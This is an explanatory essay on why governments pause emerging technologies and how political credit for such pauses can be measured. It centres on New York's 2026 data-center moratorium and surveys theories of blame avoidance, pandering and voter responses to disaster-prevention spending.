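# Political incentives for governments to pause emerging technologies

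## What a precautionary pause is and how political credit can be measured

Governments sometimes pause a technology before anyone has established that it does harm, even when the pause costs money. In May 2026 the governor of New York, Kathy Hochul, turned down calls for a moratorium on large data centers, which house the computers that run AI systems and much else, saying, "I'm not talking about a flat-out moratorium." In July she imposed one for a year, and by October she had made it a centerpiece of her re-election campaign, according to WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026).

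Hochul evidently expected the pause to help her with voters. Testing whether such decisions do help requires measuring political credit, meaning the votes, approval or standing that a government gains because of something it did. The main difficulty is showing that the decision caused the gain.

### Kinds of pause, and who can order them

A precautionary pause is a government's halt to a technology, for a time or until some condition is met, before anyone has established the harm. Its usual legal name is "moratorium." New York's pause on giant data centers fits this definition well because the state acted before measuring the effects it was worried about, and gave itself up to a year to work out how to measure them (Scientific American, *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold*). The state's environmental regulator sets aside applications for certain permits until another agency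 finishes its review, but the order does not forbid data centers (National Law Review, *New York Executive Order Pauses Discretionary Data Center Permitting Pending Environmental Review*, 2026).

A ban, by contrast, has no set end. The distinction is less clear in practice, since a moratorium that a government keeps renewing works as a ban, and a legislature can repeal a ban the year after passing it. A product suspension takes something already in use off the market while a regulator investigates. A funding freeze stops public money but leaves private work lawful. In the early 1990s, for example, DARPA, the American military's research agency, ended a ten-year program to build "machines that think" and moved the money to more applied computing. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas's survey of abandoned technologies, includes the case, though precaution does not seem to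 have been the motive.

Different bodies hold these powers. A legislature can pass a moratorium or a ban, and it can also freeze funds because it votes on the budget. A governor or minister usually has to act through agencies they already direct, as Hochul did. A regulator, such as a medicines agency, can suspend a product under powers that a statute gave it years earlier, without a vote on the particular case. Local councils can refuse permits, and in some places local voters can force a referendum. New York's order did not affect local permits.

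Voters can only reward a politician for a pause if they think that politician is responsible for it. Coen (2026), in *New York Enacting Nation's First Statewide Data Center Moratorium*, notes that the state legislature had passed its own one-year moratorium five weeks before Governor Hochul signed hers. New Yorkers who liked the idea could credit the governor, the legislature or nobody in particular. In Maine, lawmakers passed a similar bill that spring and Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, so voters could at least tell which branch supported the pause.

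### Why a reward is puzzling

The costs of a pause tend to fall on identifiable people. In WXXI News' *Hochul pushes back as Trump blasts her data center moratorium* (2026), the head of the Long Island Contractors' Association says that "real work disappears" for the crews who would have built the roads and power lines. President Trump said that the jobs and tax revenue would go to other states.

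Nobody speaks up in the same way for the people a pause protects from harm. If a pause on new data centers prevents a rise in electricity bills, voters see an ordinary bill, just as they would if the data centers had posed no threat to bills in the first place. Voters therefore can't distinguish successful precaution from needless caution, while the contractors know exactly what they lost. On this reasoning, a politician who cares about re-election should hardly ever pause anything.

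That overstates the case a little, because some benefits of a pause are visible and some of the harm it does is as hard to see as the harm it prevents. People who live beside a proposed site can see that nobody is building on it. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, looked at nuclear power, experiments to cool the climate, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. He observes that regulators are blamed when they approve something that goes badly, get little credit when it goes well, and do not have to answer for failing to approve something good. When a vaccine arrives a month late, nobody learns which people an earlier one would have saved, whereas the losers in the New York case have a trade association. How puzzling a pause is therefore depends a good deal on whether the people it harms know that it harmed them.

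### Four measures of credit

Support for the pause itself is the easiest thing to measure. Three weeks after Hochul's order, Siena Research Institute's *Siena Poll Of Likely New York State Voters* (2026) found that 52% called the moratorium the right decision and 25% did not. This is solid evidence of support for the policy but weak evidence of credit for the governor. It doesn't show whether respondents connected the pause with her, would still back it after hearing its drawbacks, or would change their vote because of it. In the same sample, 48% approved of her work as governor and 49% disapproved, so many respondents evidently supported the pause without approving of her work.

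Salience is how much an issue weighs in a person's vote, regardless of which side the person takes. Pollsters usually measure it by asking people which issue is most important. In October, Quinnipiac University Poll's *NY Governor's Race* (2026) asked likely voters to choose from a list of ten issues. The cost of living came first with 22%, followed by the economy with 19% and immigration with 13%. Data centers got 2%, WXXI News reported.

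A small invented example shows what a gap like that can do. Take a state with 10,000 voters, of whom 65% back a pause and 35% oppose it, and let 2% call it the issue that decides their vote. That is 200 people. If they divide as everyone else does, 130 of them back the pause and 70 oppose it. Suppose that half of each group would have voted that way regardless, because they already liked or disliked the governor. The pause then wins the governor 65 votes and loses 35. The net gain is 30 votes in 10,000:

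0.02 × 0.5 × (0.65 − 0.35) = 0.003

The governor's gain in vote share is the share of voters who rank the issue first, times the share of those voters whose vote it can change, times the pause's margin of support among them. If every switcher comes from or goes to the opponent, the governor's lead grows by twice the gain of 0.3 percentage points, or 0.6 points. A 30-point margin of support therefore produces a change too small for an ordinary poll to detect, and it would matter only in a very close race.

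The last term in the product is also the easiest to get wrong, because it describes the 200 and not the public. The people who care most about a pause may well be those who lose work because of it. If the 200 consist of 80 backers and 120 opponents, the same arithmetic gives 40 votes won and 60 lost, so the governor loses a net 20 votes on a policy that 65% of the state supports.

The example can also understate the gain. A "most important issue" question allows only one answer, so an issue that everyone ranks second scores zero. If the pause also sways one in a hundred of the remaining 9,800 voters, and they split 65 to 35, the original gain roughly doubles. Categories overlap as well, so someone who fears that data centers will raise electricity bills may answer "cost of living". Salience can also change, and a candidate who advertises a pause is trying to raise it. The 2% figure doesn't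 show how those voters behaved. In Quinnipiac's sample of 1,167, it amounts to about 23 people, far too few to divide between candidates.

Changes in approval or vote intention are closer to measures of political credit, because they concern the politician rather than the policy, but they are also noisy. In June, before the order, Hochul led her Republican opponent, Bruce Blakeman, by 52% to 32% in Siena Research Institute's *Hochul Favorability & Approval Ratings Edge Up* (2026). In August, Siena had her ahead by 49% to 39%, half her June lead. But the June poll sampled registered voters and the August poll sampled likely voters, a different and usually smaller group, so some or all of the drop may come from the change in who answered.

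Identical samples would not have helped much. Siena gives a margin of error of 4.2 points for the August poll, which applies to each candidate's share. The margin for the lead, the difference between two shares, is nearly eight points, so an effect as small as the one in the invented example could not be distinguished from sampling error.

Election results record real votes, but they combine voters' reactions to everything a government did and to much that it did not do. Hochul won in November by about 20 points, tripled her 2022 margin and raised her share in all 62 counties, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul won with a mandate from voters* (2026). She had advertised the data-center moratorium, but also free school meals and energy rebates of up to $200 that reached voters shortly before Election Day. CBS News (2026) described both campaigns as centered on affordability. Democrats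 also did well nationally, and in a Marist University poll 47% of likely voters in New York called their vote for Congress mostly a vote against Trump. The most useful comparison in WXXI's account may be with 2018, the previous midterm election with Trump in office, when the Democrat Andrew Cuomo won the governorship by 23 points with no data-center moratorium to advertise.

### Confounding and selection

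All four measures share two problems that better polling would not fix. The first is confounding, in which a third factor produces what looks like the effect of the pause. If Hochul's approval had jumped in late October, the pause and the rebate payments would both have been possible explanations, and approval figures alone could not have separated their effects. Confounding can also hide credit. If a government halts a technology after an accident and then loses support, voters may be punishing it for allowing the accident, and it might have lost more support without the pause.

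Selection is probably the more serious of the two. Governments pause technologies when a pause is already popular, and they drop ideas that would hurt them. In New York, Siena polled voters on the legislature's data center moratorium in June, before Governor Hochul had acted. WXXI News' *New statewide poll shows voters put affordability, data center moratorium at top* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats thought it would be good for the state. Republicans agreed by 40% to 27% and independents by 40% to 24%. Hochul changed her mind after that poll. She gave other reasons, including the scale of the 30 projects then awaiting approval, and they may have been her real ones, but the pause already had more support than opposition when she acted.

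If a researcher collects every pause on record and finds that voters mostly liked them, that is largely because politicians choose pauses that poll well. The finding would be a poor guide for a government considering a pause on something the public likes. Correcting it would require including the pauses that ministers considered and quietly abandoned because voters would have hated them, but these leave little trace. Maine's case is on record only because the legislature forced the governor to decide in public.

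Selection could work in the opposite direction if governments that were already losing support paused a technology as a gamble. Pausing would then look worse for them than it is. Governments seem more likely to choose pauses that are popular than to gamble in this way, but this is a judgment about how politicians behave and may not hold for every technology.

Researchers have two main ways to separate the political effect of a pause from the public support that may have prompted it. They can compare governments that faced the same technology and a similar public mood but decided differently, which works to the extent that the governments are alike. Or they can run an experiment that randomly assigns respondents to read about a politician who paused a technology or one who did not, so that the popularity of the pause doesn't affect who reads about one. Experiments are less realistic, however,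 because respondents react to a paragraph without having lost a contract or lived through a campaign.

### Histories of restraint

Governments have a well-documented record of halting technologies. Maas's list on Verfassungsblog includes radiological weapons, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up, and an American scheme to put half a billion copper needles into orbit for radio communications. He counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that states considered or started, and says they abandoned most of them. He also thinks the list is too short, because technologies that nobody built leave few records and later observers tend to assume that abandoned programs were never going to work.

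Maas asks whether restraint is feasible, above all for advanced AI, and concludes that the record of restraint is better than a calculation of rational interests would predict. He does not study political reward, and his cases would be poor evidence on it. He finds that worries about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure drove the decision in only a few cases. In the others, he points to cost, bureaucratic infighting or doubts about whether the technology would work. Many of the programs were also military, and governments can't easily win votes by cancelling programs that voters don't know about.

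The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, covers a smaller set of cases in more depth. It looks for situations in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because it would have harmed others. This criterion nearly excludes the question of political credit, since a governor who pauses to win votes is seeking a different kind of gain. The project's table is still useful for showing what countries give up when they resist a technology. It lists the value that some countries have forgone by resisting nuclear power as $1 billion to $10 billion a year, along with 1,000 to 10,000 lives. The table has columns for the actors, the period and the explanation, but none for what happened to the governments afterwards.

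Newer work on AI has focused on feasibility. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines whether governments that decided further development of frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) was too dangerous would still have the capacity to restrict it. Whether those governments would survive the next election is a separate question. The closest Korzekwa comes to it is an aside in which he wonders why regulators get so much more blame than credit. He guesses that they may have inherited the imbalance from politics, where placing blame is more rewarding than giving credit.

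## Theories of when a pause wins or loses votes

Political scientists were debating the imbalance between blame and credit long before Korzekwa wondered about it. Some of their theories imply that a politician who wants to stay in office will hardly ever pause a technology, because voters feel the losses a pause causes and never learn what it prevented. Others imply that the same politician will pause too readily, because a halt is a conspicuous way to look careful. Most of the disagreement is about what voters can see.

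### Credit, blame and who bears the cost

In *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974), the political scientist David Mayhew gave the standard account of political credit. He assumed that members of Congress want only to win re-election, and argued that one way they pursue this is credit claiming, or trying to get voters to attribute benefits to them. This works only if voters can believe that the politician produced the benefit. Members therefore like to bring a bridge or a grant to their district, and gain much less from a sound national economy, which no single member can plausibly claim to have produced.

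A governor can't point to a pause's benefits the way they can point to a new bridge. But Mayhew also described position taking, in which voters reward a politician for publicly stating a judgment they like, whatever comes of it. Signing a moratorium is a conspicuous way to take a position. A voter who dislikes data centers can reward the governor for agreeing with them without ever finding out whether the pause protected anyone. If voters are rewarding the position, it matters less that they can't see the benefits.

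Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians mainly want to escape blame, because voters have a negativity bias and react more strongly to a loss, or even the threat of one, than to a gain. The tactics he lists include keeping an awkward choice off the agenda, finding a scapegoat, passing the buck and jumping on the bandwagon. A temporary moratorium can combine several of these tactics. New York's order gave a state agency up to a year to answer the hard question, and the election fell within that year. Governor Hochul changed her mind after the legislature had acted and a poll had shown the idea to be popular, which also looks a good deal like jumping on the bandwagon.

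Negativity bias favors pausing a technology that has not arrived yet, because stopping it denies people a gain, while allowing it threatens them with a loss. Once people use the technology or work in the industry, the bias works against a pause, because a pause would take something away from them. On Weaver's reasoning, governments should therefore find it much easier to pause technologies that don't exist yet.

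The size of the bias's effect on votes is less certain. Research on pension and unemployment reforms has found that governments gain about as much support from expanding benefits as they lose from cutting them. Miller and Reeves (2022), in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here*, showed survey respondents different versions of an executive's response to a crisis. Their results suggest that accepting responsibility can help politically, so avoiding it may not be the best tactic. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) distinguish avoiding blame in anticipation of an event from avoiding it in reaction to one, and treat the two as consecutive decisions with different strategies. A tactic that helps a governor during a crisis may therefore not help one who is deciding whether to pause a technology beforehand.

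Weaver (2013), in *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap*, later argued that politics based on negative messages about opponents tends to end in stalemate. The effect of stalemate on a new technology depends on the law. Development can continue if companies may build unless someone stops them, but if they need a license, a government that can't decide has in effect imposed a pause.

James Q. Wilson's grid, from *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), adds the question of who will fight. Wilson sorted policies by whether costs and benefits fall heavily on a few people or thinly on many. People with a lot at stake organize, and people with a little at stake mostly don't. Pauses can land in any of the four boxes:

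| | Costs fall on a few | Costs spread over many |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits go to a few** | Interest-group politics: a town halts gas drilling, which pleases people living beside the site and angers landowners who hoped to lease | Client politics: a halt to driverless trucks protects drivers, while shoppers pay slightly more |
| **Benefits spread over many** | Entrepreneurial politics: a data-center pause holds down household electricity bills at the expense of developers and building crews | Majoritarian politics: a regulator suspends a vaccine that most of the population was due to receive |

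New York's pause belongs mainly in the bottom left box, where Wilson expected nothing to happen unless somebody mobilized an otherwise quiet public. But a family living next to a proposed site has a lot to gain, which puts the pause in the top left for them. Politicians can exploit this by finding the few people who benefit heavily and putting them at the front of the campaign. The grid helps identify who will turn up to the hearing, but not how many votes they bring, which may be few even for a well-organized trade association.

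### A rule for a politician who counts votes

A simple rule, which is only an illustration and comes from none of these writers, puts credit, blame and cost on one scale. A politician who cares about nothing but votes pauses a technology if

K + pB > C

K is the credit for acting, C is the vote share lost to the pause's costs, and B is the vote share lost if the technology does visible harm after the politician did nothing. All three are in percentage points of the vote. p is the chance of such harm before the election.

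Let K = 0.3, B = 10 and C = 1. If the chance of harm, p, is 0.05, the left side is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, which is less than 1, so the politician does not pause. If p is 0.2, the left side is 2.3 and the politician pauses. The politician switches to pausing when the chance of harm passes 7%.

In the second case, the politician expects a pause to lose 1 point and gain 0.3 in credit, a net loss of 0.7 points, whereas doing nothing has an expected loss of 2 points. A pollster would see support fall after the announcement and might conclude that the pause was a mistake, even though doing nothing was expected to lose more. A politician can therefore have a strong incentive to pause without expecting to gain votes.

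An accident in another country can lead a politician to pause a technology even if it reveals nothing about the risk at home. Voters might now be angrier with a government that ignored the warning, raising B from 10 to 15. If p stays at 0.05, the left side becomes 0.3 + 0.75 = 1.05, and the politician pauses. If the accident also shows that the technology is more dangerous than people thought, p rises too, and the incentive to pause is stronger.

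A near election lowers both sides of the rule. Suppose the chance of visible harm is 2% a month. Over two years that adds up to about 38%, and the politician pauses. With three months to go it is about 6%, the left side is 0.89, and the politician lets the technology continue. But the drawbacks of a pause also take time to appear. If only half of them appear before the election, C falls to 0.5 and pausing is again the better choice. An approaching election therefore favors pauses that are popular when announced and whose drawbacks appear later, and it discourages precaution against slow harms.

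A rival who promises a stricter pause reduces the credit the politician gets for pausing, so K might fall to 0.1. But a contractor who is furious about the pause also gains nothing by switching to a rival who would go further. Some contractors will still stay home or vote for a third candidate, so C might drop only to 0.4. The left side is then 0.6 and the politician pauses, though the same politician would have refused when C was 1. A rival who promises to lift the pause has the opposite effect, because angry contractors can then vote for that rival.

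The rule's weakness is that it treats K, B and C as given. Voters' reactions depend on what they infer about a politician from the decision, and three formal models analyze this inference.

### Pandering when voters cannot check

The political economist Kenneth Shotts and his co-authors use "pandering" to mean choosing a popular policy that the politician has reason to think is wrong. They apply the term to a proposal Earl Warren made in 1950, when he was running for re-election as governor of California. His opponent had made an issue of Communist influence in the state, and Warren proposed a law requiring every state employee to swear that they were not a Communist. Seven months earlier he had denounced a similar oath for the University of California's faculty. Shotts thinks Warren knew that the law was probably useless (Snyder 2011).

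Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts modeled such choices in *Leadership and Pandering* (2001) as a game between an executive, a challenger and voters. The executive has private evidence about which of two policies is better, and that evidence is more reliable if the executive is competent. Voters have an initial opinion about the policies but don't know how competent the executive is. They may find out before the election whether the chosen policy was right, and they elect whichever candidate they think is more competent.

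A hypothetical example shows how this produces pandering. Of 1,000 governors deciding whether to pause a technology, half have good judgment and always choose correctly. The other half read the evidence correctly 70% of the time. Voters think there is a 60% chance that a pause is right, so pausing is the popular choice. If every governor follows the evidence as they read it, 300 governors with good judgment and 270 of the others pause. Those with good judgment make up 53% of the governors who pause and 47% of those who don't.

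If the challenger has an even chance of being a good judge, voters who learn nothing more will keep a governor who paused and dismiss one who refused. If the truth comes out, a governor who got it wrong is certainly a poor judge and loses, while one who got it right wins, whether by pausing or refusing. Voters therefore keep a governor who made the popular choice unless events prove it wrong, and keep one who made the unpopular choice only if events prove it right. Snyder quotes Shotts and a co-author, Scott Ashworth, calling this an "asymmetric burden of proof."

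Suppose a governor who is a poor judge has evidence that points against a pause, and that evidence is right about 61% of the time. If voters have a 30% chance of learning the truth before the election, the governor's chance of staying in office is about 18% (0.3 × 0.61) without a pause and about 82% with one. A governor who wants only to stay in office would not follow the evidence unless voters had more than an 82% chance of learning the truth.

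Governors with poor judgment have less to gain from a pause as more of them choose it. If all of them paused, governors with good judgment would make up fewer than four in ten of those who did, and voters would start to treat a pause as a bad sign. So only some governors with poor judgment can pause without hurting their standing with voters.

The incentive also depends on how close the race is. If the challenger had only a 40% chance of being a good judge, voters would keep the governor after either choice, so the governor could safely follow the evidence. If the challenger's chance were 70%, voters would replace the governor after either choice. The governor has an incentive to pander only in the races in between. In the model, an executive can also do better by choosing a policy that is both unpopular and wrong, perhaps to appear to have special insight.

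In the pandering model, politicians pause a technology needlessly if the public wants a pause and ignore private warnings if the public likes the technology, so pandering doesn't inherently favor precaution. Both results depend on voters being unlikely to learn in time whether the choice was right. They often don't learn this in time about a precautionary pause, because nobody has established the harm when the government acts.

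Ashworth and Shotts later modeled whether good journalism reduces pandering, and Snyder reports that accurate commentary generally does. But even an unbiased press makes mistakes, and a politician considering an unpopular policy may fear that a newspaper will wrongly condemn it. In some conditions, attentive media therefore make pandering more likely. A press that criticizes incumbents only when their errors are overwhelmingly clear can leave them freer to do the right thing.

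### Rational voters who punish prevention

Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, ask why democracies do so little about climate change and natural disasters, where the costs of prevention come before the benefits. In their model, voters are fully rational but do not know politicians' motives. Voters are certain that incumbents spend less on prevention than would be good for voters, yet they re-elect those incumbents at very high rates and would punish one who spent more.

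The paper's argument depends on what high spending suggests about the politician responsible. *Local News and the Electoral Incentive to Invest in Infrastructure* (Mullin and Hansen, 2023) cites the paper for the idea that politicians can profit privately from public works. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) groups it with studies in which voters expect governments to spend prevention money corruptly or wastefully.

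In another invented example, 20 out of 100 politicians take a cut of every contract and always want to build flood defenses. The other 80 are honest and build only when the danger is real, which happens 30% of the time. So 24 honest politicians and 20 corrupt ones build. A voter who sees a new flood wall therefore thinks there is a 45% chance that the incumbent is corrupt, compared with 20% for an unknown challenger. It makes sense to vote for the challenger, even though more than half of the walls were worth building. Honest politicians expect this and stop building. Corrupt politicians who value their office also hold back, and voters keep re-electing people who everyone knows do too little.

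In this theory, voters can see the preventive measure but not the motive behind it, and the result depends entirely on their suspecting a private benefit. The theory therefore fits flood walls better than pauses, because a moratorium awards no construction contracts. Voters could still suspect a private benefit when a halt covers only new projects, since it protects the owners of existing ones from competition. A moratorium on new data centers, for example, benefits a company that already has several.

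The theory fits the finding in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) that voters reward spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. A simpler explanation from Gilens and colleagues also fits. Voters may like prevention but never hear about it, because relief follows an event that fills the news and preparedness spending doesn't. Publicity should distinguish the two explanations, since suspicious voters would punish a politician who publicized prevention, while uninformed voters would reward it.

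### What voters can see

Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Gailmard and Patty, at least about measures that voters notice. He models a game among voters, a government and a terrorist organization. The government divides its effort between measures that voters can observe, each directed at one tactic, and general measures that they can't. Airport passenger screening would be an example of the first kind, and intelligence work an example of the second.

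Voters can base their votes only on the counterterrorism measures they observe. A government that would rather spend the money on something else therefore spends more on visible protection, which wins votes, than safety justifies. Terrorists respond by switching to a tactic that the visible measures don't cover, so the waste is worse when they have many tactics to choose from. It is also worse when the government cares less about security than voters do, or cares a lot about private gains from office. The result depends on this gap in preferences, because a government that wanted exactly what voters wanted would do the right thing without electoral pressure. Voters can narrow the gap by making re-election more valuable, for instance by demanding less of the government in other areas.

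A moratorium is highly visible, with a name, a date and a signing ceremony, and it costs the treasury very little at first. Training inspectors or paying for a monitoring program might do more for safety, but few voters would notice. On this reasoning, a government under electoral pressure would choose moratoriums too often and inspectors too seldom. It should also expect developers to move their projects, much as terrorists switch targets, because a developer who can't build in one state can build in the next. The moratorium would still protect neighbors from noise, but it would do nothing about harms that cross borders.

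Whether politicians take too much or too little precaution depends heavily on which parts of it voters can see. Politicians do too much if voters see the measure and take it as evidence of care, and too little if voters see only its cost. In Gailmard and Patty's model, voters also see the measure but take it as a sign of bad character, so politicians again do too little.

Mullin and Hansen tested part of this on politicians themselves, surveying more than 650 elected city and county officials in the United States in spring 2020. Each official read about a project that would replace aging water pipes after recent main breaks and raise the average household's water rates by a third. Just over half also read that the local newspaper had covered the breaks prominently. On a scale from 0 (very unlikely to support the project) to 1 (very likely), learning of the coverage raised support by a modest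 0.06, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

The gap was much larger among officials who had faced an opponent in their last election. Their predicted support was 0.44 without the news coverage, which leans against the project, and 0.57 with it. Among officials who heard nothing about coverage, those who had faced an opponent were also less willing to spend than those who had run unopposed. Pandering theory would predict these results, since the pipes were equally broken with or without coverage and only the voters' knowledge differed.

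The decision in the experiment was hypothetical, the 0.44 and 0.57 figures come from a subsample of 375 officials, and contested officials may differ from unopposed ones in ways that the researchers could not measure. The experiment also concerned harm that had already happened. Supporters of a precautionary pause usually have no such harm to show voters and have to point to harm elsewhere, which is one reason why accidents abroad matter so much.

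### Whether anyone learns that the pause was needed

Voters can see that a government took a measure without knowing whether it was necessary. *To Act or not to Act* (Fishman and Klunover, 2020) models this problem. An incumbent faces a threat that may not be real and can take a costly measure that would certainly stop it. A competent incumbent knows the actual probability of disaster, while an incompetent one knows only the average. If the incumbent does nothing, voters learn whether the threat was real, because the disaster either strikes or doesn't. If the incumbent acts, voters may never find out. For example, a floodgate that blocks a whole flood leaves no evidence that there was one, but if a little harmless water gets through, voters can tell that the gate was needed.

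Call the chance that voters never find out y, and the probability of disaster d. Fishman and Klunover first consider backward-looking voters, who ask only whether the decision looks right given what they know by election day. An incumbent who did nothing loses office if disaster strikes, which has probability d. An incumbent who acted loses if voters learn that there was no threat, which has probability (1 − d)(1 − y). Acting is the safer choice when the first number is larger, which means when

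d > (1 − y) / (2 − y)

If voters always find out, y is 0 and a competent incumbent acts only when the probability of disaster is above one half. If they find out half the time, the threshold falls to one third. If they never find out, it falls to zero, so the incumbent acts on any risk of disaster.

In Fishman and Klunover's model, the cost of acting equals the average danger, so voters are better off with action whenever the danger is above average. With the same motives and the same voters, an incumbent may take too little or too much precaution, depending on how often the truth comes out. Suppose the average danger is 20%. If the truth always comes out, the incumbent takes too little precaution, neglecting every danger between 20% and 50%. If it never does, the incumbent takes too much, also acting on dangers below 20%. Both errors disappear when y, the probability that the truth comes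 out, is 0.75.

The electoral effect of pausing a technology depends heavily on whether other governments pause too. If one state halts and forty-nine carry on, a few years without serious harm in the other states would suggest to voters that the halt was unnecessary, so pausing alone is risky. If every government pauses together, voters cannot see what would have happened without the pause, and the threshold for pausing drops. Politicians may therefore prefer a joint pause for electoral reasons unrelated to the technology itself.

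In the model, more sophisticated, forward-looking voters also consider what a decision reveals about the incumbent's competence, and they vote out anyone who seems less competent than the challenger. If an incompetent incumbent, who knows only the average danger, always acts, while a competent one acts only when the danger is high, then acting suggests incompetence. Voters punish it, so no incumbent acts. If incompetent incumbents never act, then failing to act suggests incompetence, so every incumbent acts. The only stable outcomes are that every incumbent acts whatever the danger or that none does. In both, competent incumbents ignore what they know about the danger, and voters end up worse off than if they had judged results alone.

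That conclusion holds only if voters will replace an incumbent over even a small difference in expected competence. Still, it may explain how similar countries facing the same facts could settle into opposite habits, with one pausing every new technology and the other pausing none.

### Deliberate overreaction

*Policy Overreaction* (2012), by the Israeli political scientist Moshe Maor, defines overreaction as policy that imposes costs on society without offsetting benefits. Maor later argued that some overreactions are deliberate. When the public is frightened, a proportionate response can look feeble, so a politician may do better with a visibly large one, even though it wastes society's resources. In the voting rule, K rises with the size of the response, so the politician chooses a nationwide ban when a few inspections would have been enough.

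The concept of overreaction is hard to apply to a precautionary pause. Calling a policy excessive requires an estimate of the harm that would have happened without it, and nobody has a good estimate for a new technology. Maor allows for perceived as well as objective costs and benefits, but then a power company can see a policy as an overreaction while people living near its plants see the same policy as the bare minimum.

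Intent is even harder to establish, because a government that halts a technology for electoral reasons will say the same things in public as one that is sincerely worried or one that panicked. Private memos or polling commissioned before the decision could distinguish these cases, but outsiders rarely see them. Maor's account is mainly useful as a warning against assuming that an expensive pause was a political mistake.

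### Predictions that evidence can test

The clearest prediction is that politicians who pander will follow public opinion most closely when an election is near and the race is competitive. Canes-Wrone and Shotts examined 235 presidential budget proposals from 1972 to 1999, according to Snyder, and Newswise's *Presidential Responsiveness in Election Year Politics* reports that presidents were most responsive when re-election was near. Presidents whose approval was well above or well below average were the most willing to take unpopular positions, which fits the model's prediction that incumbents who are likely to win or lose easily have little reason to pander. Governor Hochul reversed herself four months before an election, with an approval rating close to 50%, and the theory makes pandering most likely under those conditions. Her case alone can't settle whether the theory is right, since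 the pause may also have been the right policy.

If politicians pause technologies to avoid blame, governments should react strongly to accidents in other countries, especially just before an election, even when those accidents reveal nothing about local risk. Accidents whose cause doesn't apply to a country's own plants or products can test this, because a government interested only in safety would have little reason to react to them.

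A swing in support after an accident is weak evidence that voters panicked. *Learning about Voter Rationality* (Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, 2018) shows that a disaster can change an incumbent's vote even when voters are rational and don't blame the incumbent for causing it, because the disaster changes what they can learn about the person in charge.

Wilson's grid implies that pauses will be more common where the people who lose from them are few, disorganized or registered to vote elsewhere. Weaver's negativity bias implies that pauses will be more common before an industry has local workers who could lose their jobs. Both could be true, and both would add to the selection problem. Gailmard and Patty's theory implies that if a moratorium protects existing firms, telling voters so should lower support for the politician who imposed it. A survey experiment could test this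 directly.

Theories conflict on how issue ownership, voters' settled belief that one party is more trustworthy on an issue, affects a party's willingness to pause a technology. A party with a reputation for protecting the environment might pause more because its supporters want it to. Livio Di Lonardo's model in *The Partisan Politics of Counterterrorism* suggests that such a party would pause less. In the model, left-wing governments respond to terrorist threats more aggressively than right-wing ones because they have to convince voters that they can be trusted on security. Terrorist attacks improve a right-wing government's reputation and damage a left-wing one's.

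If Di Lonardo's logic applies to technology, a party that voters regard as too friendly to industry would be quicker to halt something after a scare, while a party with strong environmental credentials could more safely wait for evidence. The logic probably does not extend to technology if the business-friendly party pauses only after its rival has promised to, and the environmental party pauses regardless.

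## Do voters reward prevention? Election returns and experiments

Researchers have tested some of these theories on natural disasters, where prevention poses much the same political problem as a pause and the records are better than for technologies. The United States government publishes how much it spends on disaster preparation and cleanup in each county, so researchers can compare both kinds of spending with how the county voted.

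### Disaster spending and the presidential vote

Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra made that comparison in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, using about 3,100 counties and the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They sorted federal programs into relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control and firefighter training. For each county, they totaled the spending in the three years before an election and looked at how the president's party did there. Their method in effect compares each county with itself at other elections, after removing the national swing, so a place that always floods and always votes Republican doesn't distort the result. They also controlled for disaster damage and the party's previous vote in the county.

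Relief spending won votes. Raising it from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party in that county, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect, and the estimate was slightly negative. The estimate is precise enough to rule out an effect as large as relief's. If voters had responded to preparedness as they did to relief, an extra dollar per person would have won the president's party about 0.22 points, but the upper end of the estimate's 95% range is only about 0.03 points.

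Federal spending followed the same pattern. From 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Counties that had voted more heavily for the president's party received more relief for the same amount of damage, but not significantly more preparedness money.

Healy and Malhotra then tested several explanations for why preparedness spending wins no votes. Projects that began and ended within one presidential term won no votes either, so the cause doesn't seem to be voters crediting the wrong president for slow projects. Larger projects did no better, so the cause doesn't seem to be that small projects escape notice. They found some support only for the explanation that it matters who receives the money. Payments to individuals accounted for the whole electoral gain from relief, while relief to communities, such as grants for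 clearing debris, won no votes. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, too little to tell whether such payments would win votes.

This is discouraging for a politician who hopes to gain from a moratorium, because a moratorium doesn't give voters money. The $200 energy rebates that New York Governor Hochul advertised alongside her data-center pause look much more like the policies that won votes in these counties.

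One program suggests that publicity can help governments win votes for prevention. In the late 1990s the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) ran Project Impact, which gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million for preparedness and worked with local businesses and community leaders. From 1996 to 2000, the change in the Democratic share of the presidential vote was 1.9 points higher in participating counties than elsewhere. But FEMA didn't choose the communities at random, and Healy and Malhotra call the result only suggestive.

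Even a catastrophe raises interest in prevention only for a while. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 30% of residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two rebuilding priorities. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. The later question allowed one answer instead of two, which accounts for some of the drop but probably not most of it.

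### How $1 of preparedness comes to save about $15

Voters' indifference to preparedness is a mistake only if preparedness saves more than it costs, so Healy and Malhotra estimated its value from the same county data.

They found that when preparedness spending over two four-year election cycles was 1% higher, disaster damage in the next cycle was 0.105% lower. Preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so a 1% increase is $6.7 million. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle in the later part of their data, so a 0.105% reduction is about $49.4 million. That is $7.37 of damage averted per dollar spent, in a single cycle.

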